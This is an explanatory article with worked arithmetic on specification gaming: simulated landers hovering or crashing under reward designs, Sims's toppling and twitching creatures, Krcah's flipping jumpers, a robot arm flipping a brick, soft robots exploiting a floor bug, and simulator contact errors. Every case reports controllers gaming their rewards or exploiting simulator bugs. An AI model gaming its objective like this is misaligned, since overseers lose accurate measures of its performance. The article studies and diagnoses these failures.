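In the worked example, raising the penalty from 200 to 1,000 reduced the required success rate from 72 to 17 per cent, which makes a very large penalty look like the answer. But an aircraft that can hover may also stay up until the episode reaches its time limit. Suppose the limit *H* is 400 steps and running out of time carries no penalty. Hovering then scores −400. With a crash penalty of 1,000, a controller that lands half its attempts scores −675 on average, so hovering is much better. An attempt beats hovering only when

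$$q > \frac{P - c(H - T)}{P + B}$$

This threshold rises with the penalty, while the threshold for beating a quick crash falls.

| Crash penalty | Needed to beat a quick crash | Needed to beat hovering |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72% | 0% |
| 380 | 42% | 42% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 76% |

The best penalty here is 380, at which the quick crash and the hover both score −400. Raising the penalty from 200 to 1,000 would slightly increase the success rate the controller needs, and the bad policy it settled on would be to hover instead of crash.

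Hovering is an even bigger problem when it is penalized less per step than descending, which may happen if the reward penalizes control effort. If the penalty per step is a quarter as large, 400 steps of hovering score −100, higher than even a certain landing at −150.

The simulated physics doesn't necessarily bring the vehicle down either. *DreamLander* (Nehma, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) simulates a lunar lander with a constant mass of 15,000 kg, although its engine nominally burns propellant. The lander weighs about 24 kN on the Moon and its main engine can produce 43 kN, so under these equations it could hover indefinitely unless the reward or a time limit ended the hover.

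*Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a similar problem with simulated pedestrians, who use energy both standing and walking. Walking to the goal at the most efficient speed uses as much energy as standing still for twice as long. If the time limit is shorter than that, a pedestrian saves energy by never setting off. A longer limit would fix this but slow down training, so the paper adds a penalty for pedestrians who haven't arrived when time runs out. Under one version of the penalty, a pedestrian could still sometimes do better by walking part of the way and stopping where the crowd became dense.

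*SALSA-RL* (2025) modifies Lunar Lander to make hovering the aim, which helps show which reward terms produce it. It removes the bonuses for landing and leg contact, subtracts 300 points for touching the ground, and adds 0.2 for each step the craft survives.

A reward for each step survived suits tasks with no natural end. In *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control*, Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues (2026) train a small quadrotor to reach a position and hold it. They give it 0.05 or 0.01 per step, depending on how fast they want it to respond, to discourage it from crashing or otherwise ending the episode. In a landing task, the same kind of reward could discourage landing, which also ends the episode. If the aircraft in the worked example gained 1 per step instead of losing 1, hovering for 400 steps would score 400, and landing at step 200 would score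 250.

Even when an objective rewards survival, the size of the reward matters. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) tested survival bonuses of 0, 1 and 5 on a simulated walker. With no bonus, the algorithm had trouble finding even a basic gait. A bonus of 1 worked best, while too large a bonus led the algorithm to collect it and neglect the other rewards.

Large penalties can also disrupt training. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a small drone flies to changing targets among obstacles and is penalized for entering a safety margin and for colliding. Increasing the penalties made training unstable under the standard algorithm the paper used for comparison.

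Several recent papers on landing a drone on a moving platform penalise waiting directly. *WaveLander* (2026) applies a small time penalty until touchdown. *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck* (2026) heavily penalises every ending other than touchdown. *Prediction-Informed Landing Window Planning for UAV Landing on USV* (2026), which covers landing on an uncrewed boat in rough seas, gives +5,000 for a successful landing and −2,000 for any other ending, including running out of time. If the penalty for running out of time is the same as for crashing, the drone can't avoid it by hovering until the time limit.

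That last reward could still encourage lingering. A separate touchdown term pays up to 1,000 at each step that the drone spends within half a metre of the deck and close to the centre of its target. Going by the formula alone, five such steps could match the landing bonus. Whether a drone could take that many depends on how soon the episode ends once it is that low. *Selfie Drone Stick* also warns that if the rewards near the goal are too generous, the drone may linger there and never achieve its objective.

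### What discounting changes

Most reinforcement learning algorithms discount the future. A reward *n* steps away counts for γⁿ of its value, where γ is slightly less than 1. With *n* = *T* − *k*, the crash now wins when

$$c\,\frac{1 - \gamma^{n}}{1 - \gamma} > P + \gamma^{n} B$$

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the 180 steps that the crash avoids count for 84, and the bonus of 50 counts for 8. The break-even penalty falls from 130 to about 75, so a penalty of 100, which was too small without discounting, is enough to make landing score better. Measured from the start of the flight, the crash scores −100 and the landing about −80.

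But discounting also reduces the total penalty for hovering, which can't exceed *c*/(1 − γ), or 100 here, however long the hover lasts. With a crash penalty of 1,000, a landing attempt now needs a success rate of 87 per cent, up from 76, to beat 400 steps of hovering.

A crash may need no penalty if continuing to fly brings rewards rather than penalties. *SkyDreamer* (2025) trains a racing drone with rewards for progress and for passing gates, and a collision ends the episode. The paper omits an earlier design's collision penalty because it hindered learning and deterred crashes no better than the loss of future rewards did. Ending the episode is a weaker deterrent for a lander that is penalized at every step, because a crash forfeits much less future reward.

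### How published flight rewards compare

The break-even formula gives a rough check on published rewards. *Intercepting Unauthorized Aerial Robots in Controlled Airspace Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) trains a drone to catch another and ends the episode if it drops below 2,000 feet, because ground contact causes errors in the flight simulation. *Vision-Guided Outdoor Flight and Obstacle Evasion via Reinforcement Learning* (Dutta, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trains a quadcopter to reach a goal among obstacles. The table counts only the basic penalties for time and fuel.

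| Task | Cost per step | Success | Crash | Steps a crash must save to win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 0.3 (main engine) | +100 | −100 | 667 |
| Drone interception | up to 1 | +2,000 | −2,000 (too low) | 4,000 |
| Chowdhury and Joshi's rocket | 0.017 | +40 to +55 | −15 to −51 | about 3,200 |
| Dutta and colleagues' quadcopter | 0.001 | +2.0 | +0.08 | 1,920 |

On these terms, crashing is unlikely to improve a skilled controller's score in any of the four tasks. The quadcopter's episodes last at most 480 steps, so a crash can never save enough steps to be worthwhile. The rocket makes 20 decisions a second, so a crash would have to save about 160 seconds of flight. In the full task, the rocket would also lose up to about 90 points that it could have earned by getting closer to the pad.

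The rocket also loses reward for falling too fast, drifting and rotating, and these penalties are much larger than the one for time and fuel. Chowdhury and Joshi put the lower bound of the per-decision penalties at roughly −0.9. At that rate, an early crash would make up for the smallest crash penalty and the lost landing bonus by avoiding only about 60 decisions, or three seconds of flight. These penalties shrink as the controller improves, so the reward favours landing least at the start of training. Training evidently overcame this, since the finished policy landed in 99.98 per cent of 100,000 simulated episodes.

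Success also depends on conditions. In a second paper, *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026), the same two researchers added wind and other disturbances. The success rate fell from 98.84 per cent with no disturbance to 88.07 per cent under the most severe disturbances. A penalty that makes landing attempts worthwhile in still air could therefore be too small in a storm.

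The quadcopter receives a small positive reward for crashing, far below the 2.0 for reaching the goal. Running out of time carries a penalty of 1.0, so any active failure scores better than loitering. In 1,000 simulated trials at a top speed of 6 m/s, Dutta and colleagues recorded 878 successes, 110 crashes, 11 flights out of bounds and one time-out. Time-outs were rare, as expected under this reward, but fast flight among obstacles causes crashes under any reward, so the figures can't show how much the reward for crashing contributed.

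*Simulating, Fast and Slow* (2024) offers a general correction, though its task doesn't involve flight. A policy decides when to call a computationally intensive simulator and loses 1 point per call, so it could get the best possible score by never calling the simulator and never finishing. The correction subtracts 1 point from each unsuccessful episode for every call it didn't use, plus 1 more. All failures then get the same total, just below that of a success that uses the most calls.

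In the worked example, which has a limit of 400 steps, this rule gives −401 to a quick crash, a failed landing and an endless hover. Without discounting, trying to land then has a higher expected score than crashing or hovering at any success rate above zero. But if a controller has never landed, its scores don't show which failures came closest, so it would need additional rewards for progress. Scoring a crash the same as a hover may be acceptable in simulation, but a designer who wants the policy to abandon a bad approach on a real flight has to penalize crashes more heavily, and then check again that hovering doesn't score better than trying to land.

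## Simulated creatures that fell over instead of walking or jumping

Simulated creatures have learned to fall over because it raised their scores, though no published aircraft controller seems to have learned to crash for the same reason. In 1994 Karl Sims, then at the computer maker Thinking Machines, tried to evolve creatures that could walk and at first got tall, rigid bodies that toppled. The simulated physics was sound, since a real tower of blocks would also move sideways as it fell, but the score counted that movement as walking. Sims's swimming creatures, by contrast, exploited arithmetic errors in the simulator.

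### A search that could change the body

Sims let the search design the body as well as the controller, whereas Feldt's programs could change the brake pressure but not the aircraft. Each creature was made of rectangular blocks connected by joints. Its code was a building plan with an entry for each kind of block, which gave the block's size, the type of joint that attached it, and the other blocks that grew from it. The plan could use one entry several times, for instance to make four similar legs. Each entry also held part of the creature's "brain", a small network that received joint angles and ground contacts and sent forces to the joints. Mutation and recombination acted on the plans for both body and brain, so a longer leg and the rhythm that swung it could evolve together.

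Sims typically kept a population of 300, let the top fifth survive each generation, and ran the search for 50 to 100 generations. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, report that a walker's fitness was its average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for clever limbs or snakelike motions, but the creatures evolved to be tall and stiff and fell over. Some turned somersaults as they landed, which carried them farther.

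Under one of Sims's rules, a joint's maximum strength grew with the cross-section of the blocks it connected, while the blocks' mass grew with their volume. A creature twice as large in every direction therefore had four times the strength and eight times the weight. This should have made walking harder for large creatures, but it made no difference to those that only had to fall.

### What a fall is worth

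Take a uniform pole of height *h* that topples without its foot slipping. Its centre of mass starts directly above the foot and ends up *h*/2 to one side, so its average ground velocity over ten seconds is

$$\bar{v} = \frac{h/2}{10} = \frac{h}{20} \text{ m/s}$$

The last column of the table gives the time the fall takes if the pole starts at rest, one degree off vertical.

| Height | Score | Time to fall |
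|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.1 m/s | 1.9 s |
| 5 m | 0.25 m/s | 3.1 s |
| 20 m | 1 m/s | 6.1 s |
| 50 m | 2.5 m/s | 9.7 s |

To match the 20-metre pole by walking, a two-metre creature would have to cover five times its own length in ten seconds while coordinating several joints. Making the pole taller only requires larger numbers in its plan. Each small increase in height raises the score immediately, whereas a partly working gait may not raise it at all.

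The formula sets no limit on height, but the ten-second trial does, because a pole much taller than 50 metres that started with a one-degree lean would still be falling when time ran out. Sims also limited his creatures' height by keeping mutated values within bounds and restricting the number of parts. The search would still have favoured the tallest bodies those limits allowed.

Somersaults scored even higher. If the pole lands flat, pivots over its top end and falls flat again on the far side, its centre of mass has moved 3*h*/2, three times as far as in a simple fall. A real body loses energy when it hits the ground, so it would need some muscle power to get all the way over. Even a partial roll adds distance, and the fall already provides most of the speed needed.

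Another of Sims's rules may have helped the fallers. To save computing time, he stopped the trial of any creature that wasn't moving or was doing somewhat worse than the weakest survivor of the previous generation. Once most survivors were fallers, this rule could end the trial of a creature that was just beginning to shuffle.

### Letting the body settle first

To stop creatures from scoring by falling over, Sims first ran the simulation without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass settled at a stable minimum height, and then started the ten-second test. Tall, unstable bodies collapsed before the test began, so they could no longer gain distance by falling during it.

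Switching off friction also prevents a creature from carrying forward speed from its fall into the scored part of the trial. A falling pole normally moves sideways because friction holds its foot in place and pushes the rest of it along. Without friction, its foot slides one way, its head goes the other, and its centre of mass drops straight down. A body propped up like a leaning ladder would also slide flat.

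A simple height limit would have been less effective, since a creature under a two-metre limit could still score 0.1 m/s by falling. For his swimmers, Sims also gave extra weight to speed late in the trial so that a single push at the start would count for less. On land, this could have increased the reward for tall creatures that fell. A two-metre pole finishes falling within two seconds, but a 50-metre pole moves fastest near the end of the trial, when the extra weight would apply.

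Settling does not rule out every fall. A block standing squarely on a flat end is stable even without friction, so it stays up. If the block is 20 metres tall and two metres wide, tipping it over one edge requires raising its centre of mass by about 5 centimetres, after which the centre of mass drops nine metres. A creature with such a block for a body and a small limb for pushing could pass the settling test and then knock itself over. None of the walkers that Sims described did this. They shuffled, hobbled, hopped, crawled like inchworms, or rocked themselves forward by wagging an appendage in the air. Many of them also rise and fall as they move, but after settling they have to use their muscles to rise.

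Tall bodies also did well in *Evolving 3D Morphology and Behavior by Competition* (Sims, 1994), in which pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube. Some evolved to be exceptionally tall and fell on the cube before their opponents could reach it. This time Sims allowed falling but made taller creatures start farther back. If a creature starts one metre farther back for every metre of height, its head lands where a very short creature would have started when it falls forward, so being tall gives it no extra reach.

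### Two ways to measure a jump

Peter Krcah, at Charles University in Prague, used a different simulator to build on Sims's work. His thesis, *Evolutionary development of robotic organisms* (2013), describes a search algorithm that starts from minimal bodies and partly protects new designs from competition while they develop. Lehman and colleagues recount experiments in which Krcah wanted creatures that jumped as high as possible, so he had to define the height of a jump.

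His first fitness function was the greatest height that the creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm off the ground. But the search occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its height alone raised its centre of gravity.

The measure rewards the height of a creature's centre of gravity above the ground, whether the creature jumps or is simply tall. If a 15 cm creature has its centre of gravity halfway up, a 7 cm jump raises it from 7.5 cm to 14.5 cm. A uniform tower 29 cm tall has its centre of gravity at 14.5 cm without moving, so it needs no controller. Each additional 2 cm of tower adds as much to the score as another 1 cm of jump.

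Krcah then changed the fitness function to the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had been lowest at the start. A tower that stood still would score about zero, because its lowest block would stay on the ground. In the next experiments, some creatures were again extremely tall, but they also appeared to jump almost ten times as well as before. Krcah couldn't tell from the numbers alone what had gone wrong, but when he watched the creatures move, he saw that they weren't jumping.

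Each creature had a few large blocks at the top of a long thin pole. It kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung up and over. This counted as a jump because the score was based on the height of the block that had been lowest at the start, which was the foot.

The heavy head makes mechanical sense because a body in the air turns about its centre of mass. Here that point is close to the head, so the light foot does nearly all the moving. If the tenfold improvement was over the earlier jumps of 7 cm, the foot rose a little less than 70 cm, and a pole of roughly that length would be enough. Its head takes 0.38 seconds to drop 70 cm. If the body makes half a turn in that time, the foot is 70 cm up when the head lands. Lifting a light foot that far takes much less work than lifting the whole creature.

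Lehman and colleagues do not describe a third fitness function, but there are at least two obvious candidates. One is how far the centre of gravity rises above its starting height. The other, which Sims had used for his own jumpers, is the maximum height reached by the creature's lowest part, whichever part that is at each moment. The table compares all four fitness functions on idealised creatures, with heights in centimetres. It treats the flipping pole's mass as if it were all in the head.

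| Behaviour | Height of centre of gravity | Height of block that started lowest | Rise of centre of gravity | Height of part lowest at the moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 cm creature jumps 7 cm | 14.5 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 1 m tower stands still | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70 cm pole flips over | 70 | 70 or more | 0 | about 50 |
| 1 m pole lying flat stands up | 50 | 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |

Sims's measure excludes the tower but not the flip. Halfway through its turn, the pole is horizontal but has fallen only a quarter of the way, because falling bodies speed up, so the whole pole is briefly about 50 cm off the ground. Measuring the rise of the centre of gravity excludes both the tower and the flip, but a long creature could start flat on the ground and score 50 by standing up. No one seems to have reported this exploit, and balancing a pole on its end might be hard to evolve, but the flip would also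 have seemed unlikely before Krcah saw it.

Sims's settling period would probably have stopped the flip, since a thin pole with a heavy head is unlikely to stay up without muscles or friction. The flip needed the energy that a tall body releases when it falls. The first exploit only required a tall body, so the settling period would not have stopped it. A tower with a broad base stays up and keeps its centre of gravity high.

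Designers can also penalise each unwanted behaviour, but then they have to balance the penalties against one another. Jeffrey Ventrella's *Emergent Morphology* describes simulated walkers evolved with penalties for head movement and head collisions. He had to adjust these penalties several times before the results were satisfactory. When the penalty for head movement was too large, it also suppressed walking, because a creature can hardly walk without moving its head.

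### A robot arm that turned a brick over

A similar error occurred in reinforcement learning, with a robot whose body design did not change. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm had nine controllable joints, including three in its fingers, and each attempt lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds.

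The arm learned nothing when it was rewarded only for stacking two bricks, because random movements almost never stack them. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for partial progress.

| Stage | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fingers close to the first brick | 0.125 |
| First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Bricks stacked | 1.00 |

In the fullest version, the reward also rose smoothly from 0 to 0.125 as the fingers approached the brick, and from 0.25 to 0.5 as the arm carried it towards the stacking position.

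The second stage is meant to reward a grasp, but it is based on the brick's height. Popov and colleagues reasoned that the brick could be 3 cm up only if the arm was holding it, but that depends on which point of the brick is measured. While they were designing the rewards, the arm learned to flip the brick because the grasping reward used "the wrong reference point on the brick". Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the bottom face, which is on top once the brick is upside down.

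Their article gives the impression that the reward increased with the height of that face. A reader asked why the arm didn't then put the brick upside down on top of the other one, which would have raised the face further. In a reply below the online copy, Krakovna and colleagues explain that the reward was a fixed amount for any height above 3 cm, so stacking the flipped brick would have earned no more than flipping it.

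A standard Duplo brick is only about 2.4 cm tall with its studs, so the bottom face of an upside-down brick on the table would not quite reach 3 cm. The failed run may have used a different threshold or a larger brick, or the arm may have held the brick at an angle.

The flip also had a limited reward, whereas Sims's falling poles could keep improving their scores by growing. The arm receives its reward at every step, so flipping a brick at step 20 yields at most 0.25 for each of the remaining 130 steps, or 32.5 in total. Stacking the bricks by step 50 yields about 100. Stacking was always the better policy, but the arm learned to flip the brick because that was easier to find.

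Popov and colleagues report two other failures from the same design work. In one, the arm grasped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it kept holding the brick and never stacked it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it received the stacking reward. The arithmetic resembles that of the reluctant landers. With 100 steps left, holding the brick earns 25. If letting go means ten steps without reward, after which success earns 90 and failure earns nothing, stacking is worth trying only if it succeeds more than 28 per cent of the time. If the arm earns 0.5 per step by holding the brick above the other one, the threshold rises to 56 per cent.

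Yet only the version with those smooth rewards learned the whole task when every attempt began with both bricks on the table. With rewards only for grasping and stacking, the arm slowly learned to grasp. Adding a reward for reaching the brick sped this up, but the arm still didn't learn to stack. Removing the intermediate rewards would have removed the loopholes, but also the guidance the arm needed.

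Popov and colleagues avoided this problem by changing where the attempts began. A controller that could already do the task carried out part of it, and the learning arm took over from there. Some attempts then began close to success, and the arm learned to stack within a million steps from the final reward alone, which gives nothing for an upside-down brick on the table. But the method needs a controller that has already learned the task, or a person who can demonstrate it.

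## Simulated bodies that gained speed from numerical errors

Some of Sims's swimming creatures broke the laws of physics, unlike the toppling towers and the upside-down brick. He scored a swimmer on how far its centre of mass travelled per unit of time, a reasonable measure of swimming, but his first simulator let creatures gain energy from nothing.

### How a time step can create energy

A simulator can't follow motion continuously. It works out the forces at one moment, treats everything as constant for a short interval called the *time step*, moves the bodies accordingly, and repeats. The simplest way to do this is *explicit Euler integration*, which calculates the new position *x* and the new velocity *v* from the old values alone:

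$$x_{n+1} = x_n + v_n\,dt, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n + a_n\,dt$$

Take a weight on a spring, or a flipper swinging back and forth, with angular frequency ω. Its acceleration is −ω²*x*, and its energy per unit of mass is ½(*v*² + ω²*x*²). After one Euler step the energy is

$$E_{n+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(v_n - \omega^2 x_n\,dt)^2 + \omega^2 (x_n + v_n\,dt)^2\right] = \left(1 + (\omega\,dt)^2\right)E_n$$

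The cross terms cancel and only positive terms remain, so every step adds energy, whichever way the flipper is moving. A real spring without friction would keep its energy constant. On a suitably scaled plot of velocity against position, the true motion is a circle. Each Euler step moves along the tangent, so it always ends outside the circle.

The table gives the factor by which the energy grows in one simulated second.

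| ω (per second) | Swings per second | Step of 0.01 s | Step of 0.005 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 3.2 | 50 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 8 | about 5 billion | about 180,000 |

Halving the step helps a great deal but doubles the computing time. Slowing the flipper down helps even more.

A programmer could easily miss the error, because drag outweighs it when the flipper swings slowly. If the water slows the flipper at a rate of *c* times its velocity, each step multiplies the energy by an average of 1 − *c* *dt* + (ω *dt*)², which exceeds 1 only when ω² *dt* is greater than *c*. With *c* = 10 per second and a step of 0.01 s, the motion dies away as it should below about five swings per second, but at eight swings per second the energy grows about a millionfold in one second.

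### Twitching swimmers and colliding corners

Lehman and colleagues report that the Euler method used to simulate Sims's swimmers worked well for typical motion, but errors could build up in faster motion. Some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small parts of their bodies.

Small parts suit this trick because they are easy to shake. Since the larger of the two blocks at a joint set the joint's strength, a tiny block on a big body had a big body's muscle. Halving every dimension of the tiny block divides its moment of inertia by 32, and the same muscle then gives it 32 times the angular acceleration. Mutation could therefore reach the frequencies where the error was large just by shrinking a block. The simulated water pushed back on each surface in proportion to its speed, so a part that moved too fast also propelled the body too hard. (This is a reconstruction. A flipper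 driven by a muscle is not a free spring, and Lehman and colleagues give no step size or twitching rate.)

The simulator that Sims described in print in 1994 uses a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method rather than Euler integration. This method samples the forces several times within each step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. The twitching swimmers must therefore belong to an earlier version, which fits the anecdote's wording that the simulator "first used" Euler. With a step of 0.01 s, the flipper that gained energy five-billion-fold under Euler loses about 2 per cent in a second under the classic fourth-order Runge-Kutta method. A small loss is also safer than a gain, because a creature can't swim faster by losing energy.

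Sims warned other programmers that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, or even round-off errors. He thought that letting them find the bugs was a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator, though not necessarily the most practical.

His jumpers exploited a different bug, in the code that detects and handles collisions. If a creature brought the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues do not say what the faulty code did, but the result was physically impossible. Equal and opposite forces between two parts of a body can't lift it by themselves. If one of the parts is also pressing on the ground, the push can lift the body, but only with energy from the muscles.

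Rebuilding the system on better software did not eliminate such problems. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes a version that Taylor and Massey built in 1999 and early 2000 with MathEngine, a commercial physics engine, using a time step of 0.05 s. Some creatures moved so violently that the engine could not resolve the forces in one step, and errors accumulated until the body parts flew off in random directions. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings and stopped the trial of any creature that caused too many or had already exploded. A shorter step would have been more stable but slower. They expected that any evolutionary search would almost inevitably run into weaknesses of this kind, whichever engine it used.

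### Soft robots that sank into the floor

Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013), in *Unshackling Evolution*, evolved soft robots made of up to 1,000 small cubes. Two of the four materials acted as muscle, swelling and shrinking by 20 per cent in opposite phases, and the other two were passive, one soft and one hard. A robot's fitness was the distance its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. The 2013 paper says nothing of an exploit, but Lehman and colleagues, who include Nick Cheney, describe one from this line of work:

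1. To save computing time, the simulator estimated how stable each body was and chose a time step to match. It used a longer step for a body with fewer cells.
2. The search pared the robots down to a few cells, which gave them a very long step.
3. During one long step, the lowest cells could move some way into the ground before the simulator checked for a collision.
4. The simulator then found cells below the floor and pushed them upwards to correct the error.
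5. The push set the whole body vibrating, and it drifted quickly across the ground.

The extra energy came from the fourth step. *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects* (Hiller and Lipson, 2012) describes the simulator, VoxCad, whose floor behaves like a spring as stiff as the cell touching it. A stiffer floor would have needed a shorter time step. Hiller and Lipson acknowledge that this lets cells sink deep into the floor in some cases. A cell falling at 1 m/s sinks 1 mm in a 1 ms time step and 1 cm in a 10 ms time step. A spring's stored energy grows with the square of its compression, so sinking 1 cm stores a hundred times as much energy as sinking 1 mm. In a real collision, the cell would have supplied that energy by slowing down as it compressed the spring. In the simulation, the cell was still moving at full speed when the spring was already compressed. Damping and later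 time steps could remove some of the extra energy, but evidently not all of it.

Although VoxCad also uses a form of Euler integration, the robots were probably not gaining energy the way Sims's swimmers did. Hiller and Lipson update a cell's momentum first and then use the new momentum to update its position. With this order, an oscillator's energy fluctuates but doesn't grow steadily, and it stays bounded as long as ω *dt* is less than 2.

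The first step of the anecdote is harder to match with the published simulator. Hiller and Lipson set the step by the stiffest connection in the body:

$$dt < \frac{1}{2\pi\,\omega_{max}}, \qquad \omega_{max} = \sqrt{\frac{k}{m}}$$

Here *k* is the stiffness of a bond between two cells and *m* is the mass of the lighter cell, and the simulator uses the bond with the highest frequency. The formula doesn't include the number of cells. Perhaps Cheney's version had an additional rule, or the robots may have lengthened the time step by losing their hard cells. A single pair of neighbouring hard cells forces a short time step on the whole body, and a body with few cells is less likely to contain such a pair. Either way, the rest of the account still holds, because it requires only a long time step and a floor that cells can enter.

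To correct the error, Cheney's team increased the damping when a cell touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed the time-step calculation so that cells sank less. Only the time-step change addresses the cause. The larger minimum size keeps the search away from bodies known to trigger the error, and the extra damping removes the energy the error added but may also slow robots that hop without exploiting it.

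The published runs suggest that the corrections worked. In one version of the experiment, Cheney and colleagues penalised robots for their number of cells, so that a robot with 400 of the 1,000 possible cells was credited with only 60 per cent of the distance it travelled. That penalty would have encouraged tiny bodies even without a bug. Without any penalty, the robots evolved to use more cells, so shrinking apparently no longer made them faster.

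### Walking up walls, and what happens on a real machine

NERO, a video game released in 2005, evolved its robot soldiers while people played. Players could put walls around their robots to teach them to go around obstacles. Lehman and colleagues report that during development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb straight up the walls and over them, because of a little-known bug in the Torque game engine. After the team closed this loophole, the robots learned to walk around the walls.

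NERO's robots only had to work inside the game, where climbing walls spoiled the training but damaged nothing. A controller for a physical robot has to work without the simulator's bug. A real flipper receives only the energy its motor supplies, however fast it twitches, and a real floor does not let a robot's feet sink in and then push them out. The search will also have spent generations refining a motion that is useless outside the simulator and eliminating slower candidates that could really swim or walk.

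For a candidate *x*, the reality gap can be written as

$$G(x) = \text{score}_{sim}(x) - \text{score}_{real}(x)$$

The simulated score is then the real score plus *G*. *G* may be modest for an ordinary controller, but it is nearly the whole score for a twitching swimmer. Selection uses only the sum, so it favours candidates with a large *G* as readily as candidates that perform well. The simulated score is therefore less reliable for the winner of a search than for a controller picked at random.

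Measuring the gap between simulation and reality directly requires testing the same controllers in both. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares eight robot-control models on RoboDojo, a robot-arm benchmark with simulated and real trials. The rank correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.81, where 1 would mean the same order in both. Swapping two separate pairs of models, with the models in each pair two ranks apart, would give roughly the same figure. The correlation measures only the order of the models, so a simulator in which every model succeeded twice as often as in reality would still score 1.

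### Contact errors in current simulators

Modern simulators still produce errors when objects touch. Zhou and colleagues built a tool that records every physics step of a robot benchmark and flags objects that suddenly move faster than gravity or contact with the robot can explain. In one trial on RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark that uses the PhysX engine, the model LingBot-VA set a can down inside a basket. In one four-millisecond step, the can's speed rose from 0.2 to 22 m/s while no part of the robot was touching it, and the can flew out of the basket.

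The cause was a threshold in the engine's distance calculation. The version of PhysX in question treats a triangle as too thin to use if its area is below about 1.7 square centimetres, and small pieces of a thin basket wall fall below that. The engine then reports an overlap between the can and the wall where there is none. In the cases that Zhou and colleagues traced, the two pieces were typically 15 mm apart. Across all the ejections on this task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm. PhysX removes an overlap within one step, and

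$$\frac{21.5 \text{ mm}}{4 \text{ ms}} \approx 5.4 \text{ m/s}$$

which is close to the measured change in speed of 4.4 m/s. As with Cheney's robots, the simulator corrected an overlap and threw the object, although this time the overlap itself was imaginary.

To see how much difference the correction makes, Zhou and colleagues placed the can at 300 resting positions in the basket with no robot present.

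| Engine and setting | Positions from which the can was thrown |
|---|---|
| PhysX, as RoboTwin sets it | 91% |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 1 m/s | 65% |
| PhysX, separation speed limited to 0.1 m/s | 0% |
| MuJoCo, default | 5% |
| MuJoCo, faster correction | 42% |

MuJoCo, another widely used engine, removes an overlap gradually over several steps, so it throws objects less often and more gently. But this works only with suitable settings, and soft contacts again allow the sinking that Cheney's robots exploited. For the can, a much smaller threshold was a better fix. With it, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 new trials on five container tasks, up from 89, and none of the trials had an ejection. The fix also made the ranking of five models on these tasks match their ranking on a real robot.

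None of this is specification gaming. The ejections mostly turned successes into failures, and the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations failed in the same way. Zhou and colleagues tested finished models, so nothing in their experiment selected for throwing cans. But a few ejections did help. Of LingBot-VA's 19 successful trials with an ejection, 10 became failures when Zhou and colleagues replayed them with the separation speed limited. A search that scored its candidates on that engine could have selected for controllers that regularly caused such helpful ejections.

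Another error, on the RoboLab benchmark, looks even easier to exploit. Some objects stuck to a fully open gripper, and a plate rose 10 cm while touching one finger. A robot rewarded for lifting the plate would not need to learn to grasp it. A rule for detecting such cases flagged 179 of 4,800 trials. In a check of 20 flagged clips, half showed an object sticking to the gripper or passing through it.

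### Policies trained inside a learned simulator

Some researchers now replace the physics engine with a neural network trained on recordings to predict a robot's next state. A policy then trains on the predicted motion. The physics in such a *learned simulator*, or world model, is only as accurate as the recordings and training allow, and the policy learns whatever behavior earns reward in the simulator.

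Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the Robotic World Model, a learned simulator for the four-legged ANYmal D. Singh trained policies inside learned simulators and then ran them in a MuJoCo model of the robot. Policies from every simulator that Singh trained from scratch made the robot fall over or stand still. The only policies that walked came from the network that the system's developers had released and from lightly altered copies of it.

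The training data may help explain the falls. The developers' recording contains 200 seconds of trotting and no falls. The part of the network that predicts falls learns only from recorded states, not from the network's own predictions. If a policy tips the imagined robot into an unfamiliar posture, the network may therefore fail to predict a fall, and the policy would lose no reward. If that happened, the missing falls let the policy avoid a penalty, much as the forces recorded as zero did in Feldt's simulator.

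Another possible explanation is that Singh's networks were too inaccurate to teach walking. The main ones learned from about 8,000 recorded transitions, while the developers reported using 6 million. But inaccuracy can't fully explain the failures. Singh also made 18 copies of the developers' own network and trained them briefly on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted the MuJoCo robot's motion better than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, yet 13 of them produced policies that failed. Accuracy on recorded motion may be a poor guide to accuracy in the states that a policy reaches as it explores.

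Short tests can also mislead because errors compound, as they do in Euler integration. Networks trained to predict a single step were more accurate one step ahead than networks trained on their own eight-step predictions. But after 100 steps, or two seconds of motion, their errors were 2.6 times as large, and policy training in this system uses 100-step runs.

Singh built the MuJoCo model by hand and tested no real robot, so these results measure a gap between two simulations. A policy can score well on the test, since the developers' own policy scored 0.94 out of 1 for walking, compared with 0.07 for standing still. Singh studied one robot with one gait on flat ground.

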